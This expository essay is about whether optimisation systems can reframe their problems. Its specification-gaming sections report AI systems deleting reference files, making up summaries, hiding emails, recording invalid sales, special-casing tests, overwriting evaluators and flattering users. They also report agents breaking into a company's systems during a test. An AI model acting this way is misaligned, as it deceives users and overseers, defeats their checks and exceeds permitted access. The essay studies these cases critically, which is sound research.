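# Whether optimisation systems given a narrow objective can reframe the problem

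## What it means to reframe a problem under a fixed objective

An optimisation system is a program that searches a set of possible answers for the one with the best score. Engineers use such systems to time traffic lights, and mathematicians use them to look for constructions that nobody has built by hand. A person decides beforehand what the system should maximise or which question it should settle. This is the system's *objective*, and the system does not normally revise it. A long-standing question in artificial intelligence is whether such a system can ever find a better way of posing its problem, or can only search within the one its designers gave it.

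People often reframe problems, as in a stock example from property management. The tenants of an office building complain that the lift is too slow. In the version that the World Economic Forum (2021) published, most people who hear this think of a stronger motor, a better control algorithm or a new lift. An experienced landlord may instead put up mirrors beside the lift doors, so that the tenants look at themselves and stop noticing the wait. The lift is as slow as before, but the landlord has dealt with a different problem, which is that waiting is annoying.

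### The parts of a problem formulation

A search needs a search space, a score and a representation before it can start. The *search space*, written X, is the set of candidate answers or actions that the system can produce. For an engineer working on the lift, X might contain every combination of motor, control program and lift car on the market. The score, f, gives each member of X a number, such as the average number of seconds that tenants wait (the fewer the better). The program, test or person that works out this number is the *evaluator*. The *representation* is a way of describing the problem and its candidate answers, for example as a list of numbers, a graph or a program. It determines which candidates lie close together, and so which ones a search reaches early, and it can leave some candidates out altogether.

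A *problem formulation* consists of an objective, a search space, a representation and constraints, such as the budget and the width of the lift shaft. The *intended problem* is what the designers wanted solved, and the formulation states only part of it. The landlord wanted contented tenants, and "make the lift faster" was someone's first attempt to state that goal.

*Reframing* means replacing one problem formulation with another so that different solutions can be found, but the word is used loosely for at least three things. A *change of representation* keeps the objective and describes the problem in other terms. For example, an engineer who thinks of a lift as a queue rather than a machine may notice that it should return to the ground floor at half past eight every morning, though the aim is still a shorter wait. An *unforeseen option* is a solution that the formulation always allowed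 but its designers had not considered. Strictly speaking, finding one changes only the designers' idea of what the formulation contains. A *change of objective* replaces the quantity the system maximises or the question it is meant to answer.

Whether the mirrors change the objective depends on the exact wording of the landlord's request. They do if the landlord asked for shorter waits, because they leave the wait as it was, but if the request was for fewer complaints, they are an unforeseen option. Under the second wording, disconnecting the telephone tenants use to complain would also be an unforeseen option, and it would be *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the literal objective without achieving what the designers intended.

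### The mutilated chessboard

The standard example of a change of representation is a puzzle that the philosopher Max Black published in 1946. A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares removed has 62 squares left. If each domino covers two neighbouring squares, can 31 dominoes cover all 62?

The obvious method is to try different arrangements of dominoes. A domino can lie in 108 positions on the cut board, and there are roughly 10²⁷ ways to choose 31 of them. A sensible program discards most of these early, since two overlapping dominoes rule out every arrangement that contains both. It still has to work through a great many partial coverings, and it can return "no" only after checking them all.

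Neighbouring squares on a chessboard differ in colour, so every domino covers one black square and one white, and 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no covering exists. The argument also works on an unpainted board. If the rows and columns are numbered from 0 to 7, a square's colour can be defined as the remainder when row plus column is divided by 2. Moving to a neighbouring square changes the sum by one and so flips the colour, while the missing corners, (0,0) and (7,7), have sums of 0 and 14, both even.

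Both methods ask whether a covering exists, and both give the same answer. Counting 62 squares replaces an enormous enumeration, and it works just as well on any larger board with an even side.

The puzzle can also be treated as an optimisation problem in the strict sense, where the goal is to maximise f, the number of squares covered. Laying dominoes along the rows quickly gives 60, leaving one square uncovered in the top row and one in the bottom. An optimiser that reaches 60 will keep looking for 62 until someone stops it. The colour count proves that 60 is the maximum, because every domino must cover a square of the scarcer colour and there are only 30 of those.

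The computer scientist John McCarthy posed the puzzle as a challenge for machines in *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures* (1964). He observed that the impossibility is easy to state in first-order predicate calculus, a standard formal language of logic, but that the colour argument does not translate readily into it. He conjectured that the puzzle would be very hard for programmed proof procedures. In *Creative Solutions to Problems* (1999), he proposed calling a solution creative when it involves concepts absent from the statement of the problem and the general knowledge around it. Colour is such a concept, because the puzzle is about squares and dominoes. The simple logical language he used for the puzzle cannot express the colours or how many squares have a given property. A search for proofs in that language will never find the 32-against-30 argument, because the argument is not in the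 search space.

Brute force solved the puzzle on a board of ordinary size. McCarthy reports that a program by Mark Stickel settled it using 256 true-or-false variables, one for each square and direction, and that by the late 1990s this took 5.3 seconds on a desktop processor. Larger boards are harder, and *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) cites a proof that resolution, a basic rule by which many automated provers combine two statements into a third, needs a proof of exponential size for the usual encoding of the puzzle. The paper instead uses extended resolution, which also lets a proof introduce variables that stand for new quantities. Its method scans the board column by column and counts modulo 3, which keeps proofs under a million clauses for boards of up to 318 squares a side. The improvement comes from changing the representation, but the counting scheme was devised by the paper's authors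 and not found by a solver.

The impossibility can also be proved without colour. McCarthy's lectures set off an informal competition for the least creative proof, and Shmuel Winograd of IBM entered one that counts dominoes row by row. The top row has seven squares. Dominoes lying within the row cover an even number of them, so an odd number of dominoes must extend into the second row. That leaves an odd number of squares in the second row, so the same argument applies there and in each row below. The number of vertical dominoes is therefore the sum of seven odd numbers, which is odd. By symmetry the number of horizontal dominoes is odd too, so the total must be even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes. McCarthy judged the proof creative after all. Winograd had got the idea from a film about teaching, in which a student starts counting dominoes this way and the teacher interrupts to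 steer him to the standard solution.

### Problem spaces and insight

Psychologists explain what happens when a person sees the colour argument by building on the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who treated problem solving as search. *Insight Problem Solving* (Batchelder and Alexander, 2012) describes a problem in their theory as a starting state, a description of the goal, and operators that lead from one state to another. The solver applies operators until some sequence of them reaches the goal. The states and operators together form the *problem space*. For the chessboard, the states are partial coverings, the operator lays one more domino, and the goal is a fully covered board.

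Batchelder and Alexander contrast this kind of problem, which they call a move problem, with the insight problem. In an insight problem, the representation that most people adopt first cannot lead to the solution. They have to find another, and once they do, the solution follows quickly from knowledge they already had. The chessboard problem does not fit neatly into either category. Batchelder and Alexander count it as strictly a move problem, one of only two among their eighteen brainteasers, and they pose it with plain one-inch squares and no colours. Their statement of the problem is complete, but the space it suggests is a bad one to search.

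Craig Kaplan and Simon (1990) used this puzzle to explain insight in terms of search. On their account, which Nasvytis and Fan (2026) summarise in *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, insight is a shift from searching within the first representation to searching a different problem space. Looking for a representation is itself a search, and heuristics can guide it. *What makes an insight problem?* describes their work as an exception among such theories, which have generally failed to explain insight. Two decades after their work appeared, Batchelder and Alexander still thought very little was known about the mental processes involved.

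If Kaplan and Simon are right, there is no obvious barrier to a program doing the same, but it would need a stock of representations to search and some sign that one of them is promising. A square has many properties besides its colour, such as its distance from the edge, and before anybody counts there is little to mark colour out. The failed attempts do contain a clue, because whenever 30 dominoes are down, the two squares left over have the same colour, but a solver that records only that each attempt failed loses this information.

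A new representation can also help with later problems. Nasvytis and Fan asked 189 people to think aloud while solving five matchstick problems, each a false equation in Roman numerals that could be corrected by moving one stick. For some participants, all five problems needed the same kind of move; for the others, each needed a different kind. Estimated accuracy in the same-move group rose from 32% on the first problem to 75% on the fifth, while in the other group it never exceeded 39%. After their first success, people in the same-move group solved 84% of the remaining problems, compared with 44% in the other group. Some of this is surely ordinary practice, but practice helped much more when the problems shared a structure that people could recognise, and they began to name the type of problem aloud.

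### When it pays to stop searching

Changing the representation has a price too, since a solver can spend a great deal of time looking for a clever redescription that does not exist. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, treats the choice as one of spending limited resources well. Let P be the problem and R the solver's present repertoire of concepts and methods. Looking for a new abstraction r is worthwhile when

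E[D(r) + C(P, R ∪ {r})] < E[S(P, R)]

Here E is the expected value, D(r) is the effort needed to discover r, C(P, R ∪ {r}) is the least effort needed to solve the problem once r is in the repertoire, and S(P, R) is the remaining effort if the solver continues as before. On the chessboard, the left-hand side is one definition plus a count, while the right-hand side is a search that grows exponentially.

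The solver has to estimate these costs along the way. Aenugu suggests watching the return on effort, meaning progress towards the goal divided by the cost of the latest step. A sustained fall in this ratio is a bottleneck. People notice it as tedium when long routine work brings little progress, or as frustration when attempts keep failing. It also appears as planning failure, when the solver finds no solution within the number of steps it can look ahead. John Napier complained in 1614 of the tedium of long multiplications and divisions, and his logarithms replaced them with additions and subtractions.

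Aenugu also gives a simple model of how many steps a good abstraction saves. Searching N items one at a time takes up to N steps. If the items are sorted into nested groups of at most C, the search takes about C times the logarithm of N to base C. With a million items in groups of ten, that is 60 steps. The saving depends on the solver being able to tell at each level which group to open, and finding groups that make this possible takes most of the effort.

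The account has gaps, some of which Aenugu admits. Aenugu deliberately does not explain where new abstractions come from, and the causal link between boredom and restructuring remains unproven. The historical cases are successes chosen in hindsight, with no count of the mathematicians who got bored, looked for a new formalism and found nothing. The inequality itself is also difficult to apply, because a solver has to estimate the effort of finding something before it knows what that thing is.

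The inequality has P on both sides, so it compares two ways of solving the same problem. Logarithms fit it well. One of Aenugu's other cases fits less well. After centuries without a general formula for equations of the fifth degree, mathematicians stopped looking for one and studied which equations can have such a formula. They had changed the question, and the inequality gives no guidance on when to do that because it holds P fixed.

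### What a fixed score can select for

The same asymmetry holds for machines. It arises in any process that generates candidates, scores them with f and keeps the higher scorers. Evolutionary algorithms work this way, as do programs that ask a language model for many versions of a piece of code and keep the fastest. If the process can also vary the representation, a new representation that brings a higher-scoring candidate within reach will survive along with that candidate, even though f contains no term for representations. If the process can also propose a different score, g, it still judges the proposal by f, so solutions that do well on g but no better on f are dropped. For example, a system that minimises waiting time would score a mirror the same as a blank wall, because neither shortens the wait.

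*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) provides good recent evidence for the favourable half of this argument. It concerns Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false makes a given logical formula true. Green, Le Goues and Brown told a coding agent built on a language model to write a specialised solver from scratch for each of 189 families of formulas, where the formulas in a family share an origin. They scored solvers on running time, counted as the seconds taken for a correct answer or twice the time limit for anything else. Many of the solvers abandoned the traditional SAT algorithms and instead recovered the structure that was lost when the original problem was encoded as a formula, then solved the structured problem directly. One of them recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard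 and shows that they require more rooks than the rows can hold. The specialised solvers were on average five times as fast as the best of four past competition winners on each family, including the time for checking their answers.

The score did not refer to rooks. Faster solvers scored better, and the faster solver was the one with the better description of the problem. The agents did not change the objective. However, the selection process deserves limited credit, for two reasons. The researchers had asked for specialists, which already encouraged exploiting structure. The score also could not reward the idea of counting rooks until it had been proposed, and Green and colleagues point out that language models have learned from a vast published literature on SAT solving.

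A similar unfavourable view appeared earlier in design theory. In *Conceptive Artificial Intelligence*, Kazakçı (2014) reduces ordinary evaluation to the scheme X, f → Y, in which a rule f is applied to a set of alternatives X to produce a set of evaluations Y. No new kind of object ever enters X. Kazakçı argues that optimising programs for a fixed set of tasks kept AI researchers from looking for systems that form new tasks, and extends the criticism to genetic algorithms, which build new combinations but do not conceive of new types of thing to build. If this means that selection can never reward a new description, the rook solver is a counterexample. The criticism is more defensible when applied to new tasks.

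The argument has exceptions in two edge cases. Pursuing g for a while may happen to raise f, in which case the process keeps g as a stepping stone but is still scored on f. A process that can tamper with its evaluator may also raise its score that way, but this is specification gaming and does not improve the question.

The first of two deeper replies is that selection is only half of such a system, and the other half, the source of proposals, may be a language model. Such a model is trained on what people write about their problems, quite possibly including the story of the lift and the mirrors. Aenugu grants that these models have inherited the representations of centuries of mathematics, while leaving open whether they can form new ones, and there is no reason why they should not inherit objectives in the same way. A model asked for a faster lift may well suggest mirrors. I think this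 reply is correct about proposals, but the loop will still discard the mirrors if waiting time is the only score. The suggestion survives only where something other than f can act on it, most simply a person who reads the output and remembers what the lift was for.

The other reply is that a higher-level score can choose among objectives. Suppose a score h counts the tenants who renew their leases, and the system tries waiting time, annoyance and other lower-level targets, keeping whichever does best by h. Such a system can replace "shorten the wait" with "make the wait less annoying", and programs that score whole formulations exist. But h is now the fixed objective, and nothing in the process favours replacing it. If lease renewals are a poor measure of what the landlord wanted, h has the same difficulty that f had. Still, h may be much closer to the intended problem than f was.

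Four questions help assess a claim that a system has reframed its problem. The first is what stayed fixed. The answer should quote the objective exactly, because its wording determines how to classify the mirrors. The second is what changed: the representation, the objective, or only the designers' knowledge of what the search space contained. The third is who made the change. People supplied the modular counting in the 2026 chessboard proofs, whereas the coding agent wrote the rook solver, at the request of people who wanted a specialist solver. The fourth is what evidence shows the change. A better score is weak evidence, because a longer search in the old formulation can also raise it. Nasvytis and Fan likewise caution that people who solve an insight problem have not necessarily had an insight. The system's output is better evidence. The rook solver's method uses rooks and rows, although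 the formula it received contained only true-or-false variables.

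## Specification gaming by simulated agents and language models

The designers of the solver that counted rooks welcomed the way it raised its score, but many systems raise theirs in ways their designers reject. Researchers have collected such cases of specification gaming for years. In each case the system produced something nobody had planned for, but it is harder to tell whether it had found a new problem or only a new answer to the old one.

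### The upside-down brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The control program sets the speed of nine joints, six in the arm and three in the gripper, at each of the 150 steps in a 7.5-second attempt. The program is a reinforcement learning agent. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in later attempts.

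The obvious reward is 1 whenever one brick sits on the other and 0 otherwise. Agents trained on this reward alone made no progress, because an untrained arm moves at random and almost never completes the whole sequence of reaching the brick, closing its fingers round it, lifting it, lining it up with the other brick and setting it down. The stages also depend on one another, since an arm that grips the brick awkwardly cannot place it. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards along the way, a technique called reward shaping. In their final version, the agent earns 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for raising the brick at least 3 cm above the table and 1 for a finished stack, with partial rewards in between for getting closer.

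The flip appeared while the researchers were designing these rewards. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company DeepMind, describes the reward as the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm is not touching the brick. This works for an upright brick, because if its underside is well above the table and nothing is holding it, it must be resting on something, and the only other object was the blue brick. But the reward did not depend on which way up the red brick was. Turning it over puts the underside on top, one brick's thickness above the table, and the arm can then let go and collect the reward with far less precision than stacking requires.

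Popov and colleagues describe the flip slightly differently, saying that the agent was collecting the reward for grasping, which they had calculated from the wrong reference point on the brick. If the rewards at that stage resembled the final ones, a finished stack would still have given four times as much reward per step. Over 150 steps the grasping reward comes to at most 37.5, while agents that stacked reliably had totals above 100. On those numbers, the flip was only the best answer the agent had found so far, not the best answer to the problem as the researchers had stated it. In another failure from the same project, which fits this reading, an agent picked up the brick but never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

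The researchers eventually trained arms that stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. Starting practice attempts partway through the task, in positions that an already trained arm had passed through, helped a great deal. With that change, the plain reward of 1 for a stack was enough, and there was no longer a reward for height to exploit. The researchers had altered the formulation, first through the rewards and then through the starting positions, while the agent worked within whatever formulation they gave it.

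### An aircraft brake and a spinning robot

Older examples come from digital evolution, in which algorithms randomly change their best candidates over many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who had used it.

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The software varies the pressure on two drums attached to the cable, and a simulator scored each version partly on how little mechanical stress it caused. Feldt expected to wait many generations, so he became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The evolved software produced forces so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft, the cable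 or the pilot. On a real ship, the same settings would call for an enormous force.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici experimented with a small robot that had two wheels and two light sensors. In a well-known design by Valentino Braitenberg, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so that the robot steers towards a light. Watson and Ficici let evolution set the strength of these connections to see whether it would produce the same design. Some of the evolved robots reversed into the light, and others spun in circles that drifted towards it. Spinning kept working at high motor speeds, where Braitenberg's robot could not correct its course quickly enough. The spinning robots also coped better with small differences in hardware and got stuck in corners less often.

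The representation is part of the explanation. Many combinations of connection strengths make a robot spin, but few produce the balance that Braitenberg's steering needs. A search that varies those strengths at random will therefore find spinning first.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. The collection is good evidence that such things happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

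### The DeepMind argument about ingenuity

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the flipped brick and the best play of game programs both come from an agent's ingenuity, which produces good solutions when the specification is right and gaming when it is wrong. Their example of a welcome surprise is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts did not expect the move, which proved pivotal. AlphaGo's objective was to win, and the rules of Go settle who has won, so a strange move that leads to a win is a good move. Someone who is only testing a learning algorithm can also be pleased with the flipped brick, because the algorithm found a way to score.

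Krakovna and colleagues accept that, on this argument, designers would have to specify tasks more carefully as algorithms improve. A weak algorithm may miss a loophole and settle on something close to what the designers meant, while a stronger one finds the loophole. The brick is a doubtful example, since on Popov and colleagues' account a stronger search might have moved past flipping the brick and found how to stack it. The aircraft brake is a better example because the overflow already earned a perfect score, so no further search could have led back to a brake that worked.

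They also write that welcome and unwelcome surprises lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart. This is right if people can judge a result only by the formulation, because the score is high in both cases. But designers know a good deal that they never wrote down, so Feldt did not need a theory to reject his brake.

How to judge other cases depends on what the designers were trying to do. A team led by Antoine Cully used an evolutionary algorithm to find fast gaits for a six-legged robot, one for every combination of what share of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait was possible if no foot ever touched the ground, but the algorithm found one in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. The team wanted a wide range of gaits so that a damaged robot would have alternatives, and walking on elbows was useful for that purpose. The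 same gait would have been a nuisance if they had wanted to measure how much a robot depends on its feet.

### Did the agents reframe anything?

On the plainest reading, these systems did not reframe the problem. Before training began, the arm's search space already contained every sequence of joint speeds, including those that flip the brick, and the reward function was the same after training. Flipping the brick and spinning towards the light were both unforeseen options. Krakovna and colleagues' comparison with AlphaGo's move 37 supports this reading. Few people would say that this strong move reframed the game of Go, and if flipping the brick took the same kind of ingenuity, it was not a reframing either.

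There is, however, a reasonable case for saying that the brick-stacking agent had an insight. In Newell and Simon's theory, a problem space belongs to whoever is solving the problem, and the people who wrote the brick reward had a small one in mind: reach, grasp, lift, place. If a person struggling to stack the bricks for this reward suddenly saw that it depended only on the position of one face, most people would call that an insight. It would also fit Kaplan and Simon's account of insight as a change of problem space. It seems arbitrary not to call it an insight when a machine ends up doing the same thing.

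The machine got there differently. The imagined person begins in the stacking space and leaves it, but the arm was never in that space. For the learning algorithm, lifting and flipping were both sequences of joint speeds that led to some amount of reward. The neural network that controlled the arm may have learned to encode the brick in a new way during training, which would be a change of representation of a sort. But the agent received the brick's orientation as an input from the start, so it did not need a new description to find the flip, and its behaviour gives no sign that it formed one.

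One story in Lehman and colleagues' collection comes closer to reframing the problem. GenProg is a program that repairs faulty software by evolution. In one experiment, it scored each candidate repair by comparing the output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and with nothing left to compare, the scoring function gave every candidate full marks. The system had altered its own problem formulation, because the scoring function no longer measured whether the output was correct.

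People did reframe these problems afterwards, and the gaming helped them do so. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller specification of the brick task would require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Nobody had thought to specify these conditions until an agent broke them. Feldt's overflow led to early work on using evolution to find software bugs and to clarify what engineers require of a design. In each case the designers learned something about the problem they had intended to set, but the agent's problem stayed the same until they changed it.

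### Gaming rates in reasoning models

A simulated arm has no information about what its designers want beyond the reward, whereas a language model usually has a written description of the task and has learned from human text what people mean by such descriptions. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured how often these models still game their tasks. They built eight settings and counted an action as gaming if it scored highly but the model's users or developers would not have intended it.

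| Setting | The model's task | What counted as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Help customers, then send each one a link for rating the conversation | Leaving out the link more often for rude customers than for friendly ones |
| Data entry | Summarise several articles, although one of the files is empty | Inventing a summary for the empty file |
| Email assistant | Decide which emails the user should read | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant |
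| Sales | Record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter | Reaching the quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Coding (an easy and a hard setting) | Write a program that passes every test, although one test is wrong | Passing all the tests, including the wrong one |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Answer a question, knowing which wrong answer the grader favours | Choosing that answer |
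| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choose between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one with a high reward | Choosing the misaligned action |

The commercial models all dated from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. They included o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic, and Grok 4 from xAI. Each gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so the most and the two Claude models the least. Average rates were highest in the easy coding setting, the sales setting and the multiple-choice setting that revealed the score.

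Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and this training had a large effect on gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four openly available models before and after this stage, and gaming rose in all four, by 32% to 170% of its earlier rate. The smallest increase was in a model that had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. On average, gaming rose by 301% in coding settings and by 43% in the others. Some of the increase may reflect ability more than inclination, because the versions without this training sometimes made too little progress on the complicated tasks to game them at all.

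Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with a lot.

Two changes to the instructions reduced gaming. The first forbade the particular exploit in each setting, which lowered the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the coding settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect smaller benefits in practice because people who deploy a model cannot usually list its exploits in advance.

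The other change, tried only in the coding and data-entry settings, let the models skip a task they found impossible or end the session without submitting any code. In data entry, gaming then fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, for which it fell to 7%. This is about as close as the study gets to reframing, because the right response in these settings is to report that the problem as posed is faulty. The models could give that response once a person had added it to the permitted answers.

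Even without the way out, the models could have reported the empty file and kept the same score. The checking program required only that every file have an answer of 200 to 500 characters. A note of that length explaining that the file was empty would have passed, and the researchers would not have counted it as gaming. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the file empty, read the checking program, saw that it tested only the format, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. The score does not explain why it chose this over an honest note, but it had been instructed to write a summary, and the invented text looked like one.

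The sales results are harder to interpret. The instructions made reaching the quota the model's "top priority" and told it to "avoid" discounts of more than 10%. The only valid sale brought in about $30,000 of the $45,000 still needed. A model that recorded a sale at a 21% discount might have been gaming, or it might have weighed a soft rule against a firm priority, as a human salesperson would. The version that almost eliminated gaming replaced "avoid" with "never", which suggests that the wording accounts for part of the original rate. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues concede that some of their settings may be ambiguous, but argue that the intended behaviour cannot have been too hard to work out, because in most settings at least one model had a low rate of gaming.

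### Can the models state the intended problem?

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do, contrasts OpenAI's o3 with an older agent that played a boat-racing game. The older agent went round in circles hitting the same targets because they earned points. It had no general knowledge of boats or races and no way of telling that its designers wanted it to finish the course. When METR asked o3 whether its plan to cheat on a programming task adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

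On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably judged its shortcuts to be what the user wanted. METR also acknowledges that a model may treat its tests as a kind of game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. But in one task, telling o3 to solve the problem in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well on METR's tasks, and METR knew of only one case in which a person had cheated in a comparable way, although people could also cheat in cruder ways, such as starting the clock late.

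An answer to a leading question is limited evidence, since the question itself may prompt the model to find fault with its plan. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, looked instead at what agents wrote while they worked. They gave seven agents built on more recent language models three kinds of prediction task, each with a shortcut that would raise the score on a public test and fail on data the agent never saw. In one of the tasks each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the value to predict is

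y = β·x + b_e + noise

Here x is a list of 50 measurements, β is the set of weights linking them to y, and b_e is an offset specific to entity e that cannot be inferred from the measurements. The intended solution is to estimate β. An agent can score better on the public test by looking up each entity's average y in the training data, because that average includes b_e. The lookup doesn't help on the hidden data, which contain only new entities.

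Across all the tasks, the two language models that served as judges classed 57.1% of runs as gaming, and the figure for the entity task was 82.5%. One can fairly object to counting the entity task, because looking up customers' past behaviour is ordinary good practice if the same customers will come back, and is a mistake only when the intended problem is about new customers. Half of the runs began with a prompt that asked for a high score and did not mention validity. The prompt for the other half explicitly warned against this sort of overlap and other leaks, but the rate over all tasks fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. The effect varied widely between models, with the warning cutting GPT-5.4's rate by 24.4 percentage points while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3.

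Prasad and colleagues then had another judge look for signs of awareness in the runs that both earlier judges had classed as gaming. An agent showed awareness if it named the shortcut or questioned its own method. Six of the seven agents did so in at least 88% of those runs. The exception was Kimi K2.5, which showed no sign of awareness in 47.1% of its 34 runs. An agent can name a shortcut without recognising it as a fault, and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually presented its shortcut as a successful strategy.

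The study's results are also a reason not to rank models by a single set of tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest gaming rate of the seven models, at 76.1%, whereas earlier Claude models had the lowest rates in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings.

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR judged that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the scorer worked.

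Unlike the simulated arm, many language models can describe both the intended problem and the loophole in the formulation, sometimes within the same run. Even when they still act on the loophole, the obstacle is not an inability to express the better formulation. OpenAI, quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, attributes the oversteps of its model GPT-5.6 Sol to "overeagerness to complete the task" and to reading users' instructions too permissively. On this account, the model treats anything not forbidden as allowed. Its search space is then larger than the one its users have in mind, and many of its exploits are unforeseen options in the same sense as the flipped brick.

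### Changing the training and keeping the score

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits a set of small simulated worlds built for safety research. It concludes that gaming is inherent in optimising an imperfect score with a capable model, rather than a result of particular training choices. If this is right, improving the score is the only real remedy.

A result from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) counts against the strong version of that claim. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method that keeps the faulty score but changes the prompts used in training. The model first answers under a prompt that discourages gaming. The trainers then replace that prompt with one that permits gaming, and update the model as though it had answered the permissive prompt. If an answer games the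 score anyway, it still receives a high score, but the model learns to game when the prompt permits it rather than by default. From its honest answers, the model learns to behave well even when the prompt permits gaming.

Recontextualisation reduced four kinds of gaming: tailoring chat answers to the grading criteria at the expense of quality, writing code that treats incorrect tests as special cases, overwriting the evaluation function, and flattering the user. It acts on the source of proposals and leaves the score unchanged, so the score cannot have been the only cause of the gaming.

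This is modest evidence about reframing. When a model has learned not to write special cases for an incorrect test, the test is still incorrect. Someone has to notice the error and replace the test, and the method does not train the model to do either.

### How scoring changes the finding

Anyone who measures a model's ability has to decide how to count successes that the model achieved by gaming the test. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR tried to estimate this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows.

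| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The model and its attempts are the same in every row, yet the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The estimate depends on the task length at which the success rate drops to one half, so a few long tasks can change it a great deal. If cheating counts as success, the model appears to keep succeeding at the longest tasks available, and the estimate exceeds the top of METR's scale. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide.

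METR's usual rule measures how often the model solved the problem as intended. It may underrate the model's ability, since a run that ends in cheating does not show whether an honest attempt would have succeeded. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get a high score by any means, which is a real ability but not the one the tasks were meant to test. All three figures also depend on whether METR caught the cheating. METR adds that the wording of its prompts can affect how much the model cheats, and it does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark results, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

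## Road traffic: closing a road and blocking a ramp

The choice of score also determines how to classify Braess's paradox, in which closing a road can shorten everyone's journey. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described the effect in 1968. Many people who work through his example had attributed congestion to a shortage of road, and come to see that it can also arise because drivers choose their routes without coordinating. A computer program may recommend the same closure without any such change in understanding, provided that its search space includes deleting a road.

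### Braess's paradox in numbers

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning. One route passes through town A and the other through town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes when T cars use it. The road from A to End is wide and takes 45 minutes however many cars there are. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order, so Start to B takes 45 minutes and B to End takes T/100 minutes.

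If x drivers go through A, their trip takes x/100 + 45 minutes, while the trip through B takes 45 + (4,000 − x)/100 minutes. Drivers on the slower route switch until the two times are equal, which happens at x = 2,000. Every trip then takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the authorities build a road from A to B that is so short and fast that driving along it takes practically no time. The first driver to try Start–A–B–End spends about 20 minutes on each narrow road and arrives after 40. Others follow, and the narrow roads fill up. But even with all 4,000 cars on it, the narrow road to A takes only 40 minutes, so going through A is always a faster way to reach B than the 45-minute road. The same holds for drivers at A, who can reach End through B in at most 40 minutes or take the wide road in 45. Everybody therefore uses the new road, and the journey takes

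4,000/100 + 0 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes.

No driver gains by returning to either of the old routes, because the trip would take 85 minutes, with 40 on a narrow road shared with nearly everyone else and 45 on a wide road. All 4,000 drivers would save 15 minutes if they agreed to ignore the new road, but each would be tempted to break the agreement because a trip using the shortcut would again take about 40 minutes.

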